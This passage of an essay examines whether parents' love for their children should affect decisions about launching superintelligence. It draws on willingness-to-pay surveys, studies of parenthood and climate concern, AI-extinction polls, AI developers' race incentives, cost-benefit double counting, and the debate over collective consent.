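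| American car buyers | Road accidents | 1.0 | 0.5 |

(The lower Hattiesburg figure allows for the delay before a skin cancer would appear.)

Most of these weights are fairly close to 1. People will usually pay more to protect a child than themselves, but the child's longer future could account for much of the difference. Discounting distant years at 3% makes that future count for less, which raises each weight by about half. With or without discounting, most of the weights fall within the range that the earlier calculations covered.

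The last two studies in the table have the advantage of measuring real spending, but their results are fragile. The helmet study assumes that every helmet lasts four years. If children's helmets last two years and adults' last eight, the estimate for children is higher than the estimate for adults.

The other four are surveys, so nobody had to pay what they offered. Many people also struggle with small probabilities. Someone who would pay $900 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 should pay nearly $4,500 to remove one five times as large, and a respondent who offers $900 for both probably hasn't understood the numbers. People offered more for a larger reduction in every survey, but their offers rose nearly in proportion only in the French survey and the national American one, by Hammitt and Haninger (2010). These two more trustworthy surveys give weights of about 0.9 and 1.5.

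Dividing by years is also questionable, because people don't seem to value their lives that way. *Willingness to pay for improving fatality risks and asthma symptoms* estimates the value of a statistical life at $14.1 million for a child of four and $3.7 million for an adult of 30. The value then rises until age 66, even though a 66-year-old has far fewer years to lose than a 30-year-old. Bostrom's formulas need a weight per year, but parents may not think in those terms.

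What parents pay for their own safety may be partly for their children too. According to *Value of Risk Reduction*, younger parents will pay more than other young adults to reduce their own health risks, and more again for each additional young child. Presumably they want to be around to bring the children up. If so, comparing what they pay for a child with what they pay for themselves understates how much they care about the child. (Middle-aged adults will pay less for their own health when there are teenagers in the house, which parents of teenagers may find easier to explain than economists do.)

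A father who pays to protect his son may be paying partly to spare himself grief. A sudden extinction would leave nobody to grieve, so that part of the payment is not evidence of how he should regard a failed launch. The surveys measure what people would give up for a child's safety, but they don't separate what people would give up for the child's sake from what they would give up to avoid grief.

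The surveys also describe the wrong transaction. Robinson and colleagues included only studies of what people would pay to make a child safer, and left out studies of what they would accept to let a child be less safe. The two kinds of answer differ greatly, for reasons economists don't understand well. A parent who launches superintelligence for the sake of a longer life is doing something much closer to accepting payment. The mother who refused 30 extra years because of a 5% risk to her daughter would have needed a weight of over eight and a half to justify her refusal by counting years. No survey in the table gives a weight above 1.5, but none of them covered putting a child in danger for one's own benefit.

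### When the danger is everybody's

Parents who gladly buy a bicycle helmet to protect their own child may not pay to reduce a danger that threatens everyone, because most of the benefit would go to strangers. Climate change is a slower danger than a failed launch and less likely to kill everyone, but researchers have observed how people respond to it before and after they have children.

Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020), in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, used seven waves of a New Zealand survey covering about 23,000 people and 1,522 births. Having a child did not significantly change people's belief in climate change, or what they said they had given up or would give up to protect the environment. First-time parents may have become more likely to believe that climate change is real, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They also discuss a British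 study in which people with a new child did slightly less for the environment than before.

In *From parenthood to planet care?*, Zoch and Kapelle (2025) analysed 3,746 births in German surveys from 1984 to 2020. Around the time of a birth, parents became slightly less likely to say they were very concerned about the environment or the climate, but their concern returned to its earlier level as the children grew. These average changes never exceeded about two percentage points. Fathers worried less about the environment while mothers worried more, but the pattern was reversed for climate change, which is hard to explain with a simple account of maternal or paternal instinct.

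Like Parfit's fishermen, parents may fail to cut back even though they love their children. But worrying about the climate requires no sacrifice, and the surveys found that parents' worry hardly changed either. Zoch and Kapelle suggest that parents of young children concentrate on more immediate demands. If they are right, having a baby gives parents a larger stake in the distant future but leaves them less time to think about it.

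Reminding parents of a child might affect their decisions more than having a child does. In *Climate Action for (My) Children*, Fornwagner and Hauser (2021) gave each of 368 parents in Innsbruck €69, which they could keep or spend on trees for the nearby mountains at €1.50 each. Every parent had come with a child aged 7 to 14. A quarter of the parents decided alone, while the others decided in front of an unrelated adult, an unrelated child or their own child.

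Parents who decided alone bought an average of 37.1 trees out of a possible 46, and those whose own child was watching bought 39.6. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it came close to statistical significance only when the researchers adjusted for factors such as education and employment. Two-thirds of all the parents spent all the money available to them, so a watching child could not have raised the average much.

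The effect was clearer among the 312 parents who had finished secondary school. They gave more in front of their own child than in front of a stranger's. Among the 51 who had not finished, the stranger's child seemed to make the most difference, but these parents were spread over four groups, so I would not rely much on that result.

Everyone in this experiment was a parent, so it tests the effect of a child's presence, not of parenthood. A watching child also gives a parent other reasons to be generous, such as setting a good example. The trees would do almost nothing for that child, since all 46 would offset only a tenth of one Austrian's yearly emissions.

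Other evidence also suggests that it matters whether people have their children in mind. Anthropocene's *Many people believe climate change is happening, but most don't act. Why?* (2025) describes a comparison of 17 ways to encourage climate action. The most effective was to get people thinking about the future, especially their own and that of people they care about. *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* describes how children can also influence their parents by passing on what they have learned. A newborn can't do that, which may help explain why births alone change so little.

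### Daughters in Congress and the boardroom

Most of those parents had little influence over the danger they were asked about. Politicians and chief executives have more, and several researchers have studied whether their children affect how they use it.

In *Female Socialization*, Washington (2008) compared members of the US Congress who had the same number of children. Each daughter made a member more likely to vote liberally, particularly on reproductive rights. Parents rarely choose a child's sex, so this comparison is more convincing than one between parents and childless people, who differ in many other ways.

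The effect may not have lasted. Costa, Greenlee and colleagues (2019), in *Family Ties?*, studied men who served in Congress between 2007 and 2017. Once they took party into account, having a daughter did not predict whether a man supported bills on women's issues. Family life may have little influence on members' support for bills when Congress is sharply divided by party.

*Shaped by Their Daughters* (Cronqvist and Yu, 2017) studied 416 chief executives of large American companies and their 1,084 children. Companies whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9.1% higher than the median company on a standard rating of social responsibility. This difference came mostly from policies on diversity, the environment and employees, and was about a quarter of that associated with having a woman in charge. Cronqvist and Yu estimate that the extra programmes cost the median company 10.4% of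 its net income each year, though the money was the shareholders' rather than the parent's.

Cronqvist and Yu explain their result by suggesting that parents take on some of their children's preferences, and that women tend to care more about other people than men do. Taking on a child's preferences is different from wanting to keep the child alive. A parent who acted only to protect their children would have the same reason for caution with sons as with daughters, because either would die in a failed launch. These studies are good evidence that a child can change what a powerful person does, but they don't show whether chief executives with children take fewer risks with everyone's lives than those without.

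### What parents think about AI

Some parents connect AI with their children's survival. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder, walking home after dropping her children at elementary school, stopped abruptly in the street while scrolling through warnings from AI insiders that the technology could cause human extinction.

Parents in general are more optimistic about AI than other people. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 44% of American parents with children under 18 expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 27% of other adults. Parents were also more likely to feel hopeful (34% against 21%) and excited (28% against 13%) about advances in AI. Age may explain some of the gap, since the parents are probably younger on average than the other adults, many of whom have retired. YouGov's questions covered everyday matters such as homework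 and health advice, and someone who likes AI for those purposes may still fear that it will kill their children.

Many Americans fear human extinction from AI, but few treat it as urgent. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of the whole sample named AI as one of their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name AI, and many of them must have children.

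"Don't care" seems too harsh. People may think they can't do anything about it, or find it too unpleasant to think about. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because the warnings lack a connection to their own lives. A child seems an obvious connection, but parents still have to make it, as Kinder did on her way home from school.

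### Would they endanger their own children?

Many people who build AI have families, but this may be less reassuring than it seems. The argument for reassurance is that a father would not build something he thought might kill his own children. On this view, if he carries on, the danger must be small, and if it becomes serious, he will stop.

Executives sometimes talk publicly about their children in this spirit. Cronqvist and Yu quote a letter in which Mark Zuckerberg, whose company now develops AI, told his daughter that she had given her parents "a reason to reflect on the world we hope you live in". There is no reason to doubt that he meant it, but someone who reflects on the world he wants for his daughter may conclude that she needs better technology as soon as possible. The letter is not about extinction, and we can't tell from it, or from the fact that he has children, how he would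 weigh a risk to their lives.

Family ties can hold a developer back only if he believes the danger is real. Some developers apparently do. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reports that people in the AI industry think the technology could exterminate humanity within the decade. Others think the danger is negligible, so their children give them no reason to stop. Loving parents used to smoke in closed cars with their children for the same reason: they didn't think it was dangerous. These developers' willingness to continue should not reassure others much, since it shows only what they believe.

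Like most of the worried voters, a developer may also believe in the danger without acting on that belief. He has more power than they do, but he also has a company to run, and children are rarely present when he and his board make decisions.

He must also think that his own restraint would make his children safer. For most people who work on AI, the difference would be tiny. Take an engineer with two children who thinks that her work adds one in a million to the risk of extinction. If she values her own life at $9 million, near the figure that American government agencies were using in 2016, and each child's at 1.8 times as much, the added danger to the three of them is worth

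($9 million + 2 × $16.2 million)/1,000,000 ≈ $41.

AI companies pay their engineers rather more than that! Across eight billion people, the same one in a million amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The engineer could love her children as much as any parent does and still find that her family gives her almost no reason to resign, because nearly all the harm would fall on other families. If a chief executive's decisions added one in a thousand, the danger to a family like hers would be worth about $41,000 at the same prices, against eight million expected deaths. (A rich parent would pay much more for safety, but would usually have more to gain from carrying on as well.)

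A chief executive may even think that stopping would put her children in greater danger. Suppose she believes that a launch by her company would carry a 10% risk of extinction and a launch by its only rival 15%. If the rival will go ahead whatever she does, pulling out raises her children's risk by five percentage points, so the more she cares about them, the harder she will try to launch first.

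The rival's chief executive may have children too, and may believe that his company is the safer one. They can't both be right. Worse, their competition may itself make the launch more dangerous. If hurrying would raise the risk to 20% whoever won, then by her own figures her children would be safer if she let him win without a race. To justify competing for her children's sake, she has to count the haste that she causes in both companies, and not only compare her intentions with his. (The two parents in the earlier race had a reason to compete even without thinking their own company safer.)

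Lastly, the argument from family ties omits what the children might gain. A developer who expects a successful launch to give his children much longer lives may endanger them for what he believes is their own good.

Even for parents who can delay a launch, the best date comes before the danger has disappeared. With real death rates and an initial risk of 20%, the best date for the 45-year-old with two young children came when the risk had fallen to about 3%. So a developer who believed in the danger, could control the date and cared about each child's years as much as his own would still choose to launch with a 3% chance of killing both children, which amounts to an expected 240 million deaths worldwide.

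## Counting parents' concern in public policy

A government official deciding whether to allow a launch is responsible for everyone, so she already counts each child once, including the developer's two children and the schoolteacher's son. On many theories of well-being, the parents would also lose something if their children died, and it is harder to decide whether she should add that loss to the children's own.

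### One death entered twice

In a family of a mother and her son, the mother can expect 35 more years and the son 75. If both die, the official counts a loss of 110 years. If the son's whole good is part of his mother's, with a family weight of 1, her loss rises to 110 years while his is still 75, for a total of 185. No one has lost more years than before, but the official has counted the son's 75 years twice, once as his loss and once as hers.

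The number of extra entries depends on how many people love the child. If a ten-year-old girl has two parents and four grandparents who each give her a weight of a half, she counts for four times as much as a girl of the same age who lives in a children's home and has no family. If the official could afford to repair only one of two dangerous bridges, she would have to choose the one the first girl crosses, even if three children from the home crossed the other.

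Whether it is a mistake to count a son's death as a loss to his mother as well as to him depends on what well-being is. A hedonist who adds the mother's grief isn't counting the death twice, because her grief is a separate harm. Double counting arises on views that make the child's whole good part of the parent's, such as the unrestricted desire theory or Aristotle's idea of children as other selves. Even then, someone who holds such a view can insist that the death is bad for two people, so a complete list of losses has to include it twice.

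The example of the children's home raises a better objection than the arithmetic does. It seems unfair to protect a girl less because fewer people would miss her, even if the list is complete, and whether it includes grief or the whole of her good.

### Forgetting what the other person pays

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to put a value on public safety. In a survey that Bergstrom (2004) discusses in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, people in Greensboro, North Carolina, said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. If officials counted that full amount, many more safety projects would look worthwhile.

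Bergstrom uses the example of a couple, Alice and Bob, to show what could go wrong. They keep separate budgets and can rent a larger apartment, with a study for her and a lounge for him, for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have one. These amounts total $300, so apparently they should move.

But if they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100, so Alice and Bob are each $25 worse off. Alice cares about Bob half as much as about herself, so his loss is as bad for her as losing another $12.50. The $50 she offered for his lounge was what she would pay for him to have it free. Once she also counts his rent, her concern for him makes the move look worse to her, and his concern for her makes it look worse to him.

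The result holds whenever people's concern for one another is what Bergstrom calls purely altruistic, meaning that each person cares about the others' well-being as those others see it. If the total that people would each pay for their own benefit alone is more than the project costs, the cost can be shared in a way that leaves everyone better off.

A project that fails this test can occasionally be better for everyone, because a father may be glad to lose a little so that his daughter can gain. Bergstrom shows that the private sums are nevertheless a reliable guide to whether a society should provide more or less of something. This result requires some standard assumptions about preferences and costs, and a starting point from which no transfer of money alone would make everyone better off.

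Concern only for another person's safety has the opposite result. Jones-Lee (1991) proves in *Altruism and the value of other people's safety* that, within a utilitarian framework, officials should count such concern in full if and only if people care about others' safety and about no other part of those others' wellbeing. Suppose Alice and Bob are considering two smoke alarms instead of two extra rooms, at the same prices. If each wants the other to have an alarm and does not mind how poor it makes the other, each gets $150 worth of what they want for $125, so they should buy the alarms.

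Few parents care only about their children's safety. A mother who wants her grown-up son to have a smoke alarm usually also wants him to be able to afford dinner. People might even care more about one another's money than about one another's safety. In that case, as Long points out in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, the usual practice of ignoring altruism makes the estimated value of a life too high instead of too low.

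The economist Michael Hanemann objected that a value held for altruistic reasons is as legitimate as any other. That seems right, but Alice's $50 leaves out Bob's half of the rent whatever her motives. To include it, Per-Olov Johansson suggested that surveys ask people what they would pay for a project if everyone else had to pay exactly what it was worth to them. The others would then break even, so an altruist would have no reason to add anything on their behalf.

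### Wishes about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also wanted to avoid double counting, but he argued from equality, not from costs. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), as summarised in BLTC Research's *Preference*, he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person does or gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that people have a right to equal consideration when a government hands out goods and opportunities, so the government should respect their personal preferences and ignore their external ones.

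This protects the girl in the children's home, whose claim no longer counts for less than that of a child with six devoted relatives. It also protects people whom others dislike, because if the official counts love as adding to the weight of someone's life, it is hard to see why hatred shouldn't subtract from it.

A bereaved mother could reply that she has lost something herself and doesn't just have opinions about somebody else's life. Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences partly allows for this. Her preference not to spend years in grief is personal, and her wish to bring up her son is largely personal because it is about what she does. Her wish that he be happy at sixty, after her own death, is external. Parfit's success theory draws a similar line.

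Leaving that grief out of road safety decisions would ignore real harm to people who are still alive. An official could count it without neglecting the girl in the home by adding the same average amount for every death. Grief would then justify spending more on safer roads, but would not affect whose road was made safer first. A sudden extinction would leave nobody to grieve, so the part of a parent's loss with the strongest case for being counted separately would disappear.

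Very young children raise a different difficulty because they cannot state preferences. If the official added up what people said they wanted but left out what parents said about their children, a baby would count for nothing. Someone has to answer for the baby, and a parent is usually the best person to do it. Bergstrom therefore treats what parents would pay for their children's health as a private value and includes it alongside what they would pay for their own health.

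When a parent's answer replaces the child's, it is counted once. It is only evidence of what the child has at stake, and sometimes poor evidence. A father who would pay little for his son's safety may be short of money or find the boy difficult, but neither makes the boy's life worth less.

### What caution costs the child

When a government protects a child from a dangerous launch of superintelligence, the child may lose the extra years of life that a successful launch would have brought. Parents who care about the child's overall well-being should count those years as well as the danger.

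Suppose that a successful launch would add 20 years to each life in the family of two, and that the alternative is never to launch. If the official counts each person once, the acceptable risk is 1 − 110/150, or about 27%. If she also adds the mother's concern for her son's whole life at a weight of 1, both his 75 years without a launch and his 95 years with one go in twice, and the acceptable risk falls slightly, to about 24%. (Across a whole society, even this small shift may vanish, for the reasons behind Bostrom's "wash".)

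If the official adds only the mother's fear that the launch will kill her son, the calculation counts the son's possible loss of 75 years twice but his possible gain of 20 years only once. The acceptable risk then falls to about 18%.

Jones-Lee's rule would allow the last calculation only if the mother cared whether her son survived but not whether he got the extra 20 years. Some parents may be like that, but most would presumably want their children to have the medicine if it were safe. An official who receives thousands of letters from frightened parents should therefore take them seriously as evidence of what children stand to lose, and as a reason to check her estimate of the danger. But she should not add the parents' fear to a total that already counts the children's losses.

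### What the living should spend

Much of what governments could do about extinction is to spend money making it less likely, and even a calculation that leaves out parents' concern for their children can justify a great deal of that spending. American agencies value a life at around $10 million. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that at that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person.

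Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and that people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which they face at the end of a period of about ten years. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The left-hand side is the ratio of spending on safety to remaining consumption. With a risk of 1%, a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption and a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend nearly 1.8% of GDP on safety.

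Jones's full model gives a much higher figure. Its main case again assumes a 1% risk. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%.

| Change to the main case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
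| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money could remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future generations also count, modestly | 29.5% |

The full model's figure is much higher than 1.8% mainly because safety spending is much more effective in it. At the best level of spending, *η* is about 0.28 instead of 0.01. I would trust this assumption about effectiveness least, and if spending were five times less effective than in the main case, the best amount would be zero. Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. On average, the best share was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

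In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They propose a set of measures they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people in that decade by a tenth of a percentage point.

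Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the range the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. Americans who are already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, and their share alone, about $517 billion, would cover the cost.

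These figures are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think half a percentage point is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

Neither calculation adds anything for parents' concern about their children, although the value of a life may already include a little of it, since parents pay for their own safety partly for their children's sake. Jones's main case also gives future generations no value. His more generous case includes as many future people as are alive now, each with twice as much life ahead as the average living American, but he counts them without regard to whose descendants they are.

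The case for leaving altruism out may not apply to descendants who do not exist yet. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, including commitments to future generations. They draw on Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who hold that people really do lose welfare when others compromise these commitments. Shulman and Thornley accept that concern for people who share the cost of a project should cancel out, as it did for Alice and Bob. But future generations will not have to pay for what we build for them now, such as refuges from which survivors could restart civilisation. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government would be justified in spending $1.65 billion a year.

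So Ruth's hope for a grandson may have a better claim to its own entry than her love for her living daughter. The daughter is already in the total under her own name. On a person-affecting view the unborn boy isn't, so Ruth's wish for him duplicates nothing. An official who took an impersonal view would give the boy his own entry, and would then have to be careful about adding Ruth's. (If the government borrowed the money for the refuges, he might also end up paying for part of them.)

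### An official's own children

Shulman and Thornley observe that although a safer world is in many people's interest, few people have a self-interested reason to work for one, because whoever does the work bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. The engineer whose own family bore only $41 of the danger she added was in this position. Somebody has to take responsibility for the rest of the danger, and concern for her family will not make her do so.

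An official who is also a parent may find the danger easier to imagine, and that could make her more careful. But her two children are already counted among more than eight billion people, and counting them again would make no measurable difference. If she decided as a mother, the date would depend on her household. Giving a 75-year-old grandmother the same weight as each child brought the 45-year-old parent's best date forward by about 11 years, and the death of an official's mother should not delay the date for everyone by that much.

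Even an official who added everything up correctly would be deciding for people she had not asked. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with you and your two closest relatives in a taxi as a bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and you refuse. When Häggström wrote this, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Häggström thinks Altman had even more reason for restraint than the driver, partly because the driver asked his passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the people he might be putting at risk.

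Medicine's rule of informed consent is hard to apply to a risk that everyone shares. If each person had a veto, one refusal would stop the launch, and the same rule would have stopped most of the large projects that made people richer. If nobody has a veto, some people face the danger without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would not call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

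Bostrom could answer that nobody agreed to the ordinary deaths that continue while the world waits, and that a majority of healthy voters could make the sick keep waiting. This is a serious objection to treating delay as neutral. The taxi story also makes refusal easy, since the passengers would gain only five minutes. If your daughter were bleeding in the back seat and those minutes might save her, you might well tell the driver to jump. But he would still have to ask the other passengers, because they might have no one to save.

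Voters who agree to the risk of one release have not necessarily agreed to the risk of later ones. Häggström warns that a company that thought a 2% risk of extinction acceptable for one model might accept it again for each later model. If every release carried that risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Voters would need to know the total risk they were accepting and how many releases it covered.

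About a quarter of the people exposed are children under 15, who cannot vote. Their parents could speak for them, as they do when a child needs an operation. A parent who voted for his daughter as well as for himself would be giving her the one vote she is owed, not counting her twice, but he would have no authority to vote for other people's children. If the taxi driver had his two children in the front seat, his willingness to jump would show that he trusted his own judgement, but he would still need the passengers' permission.
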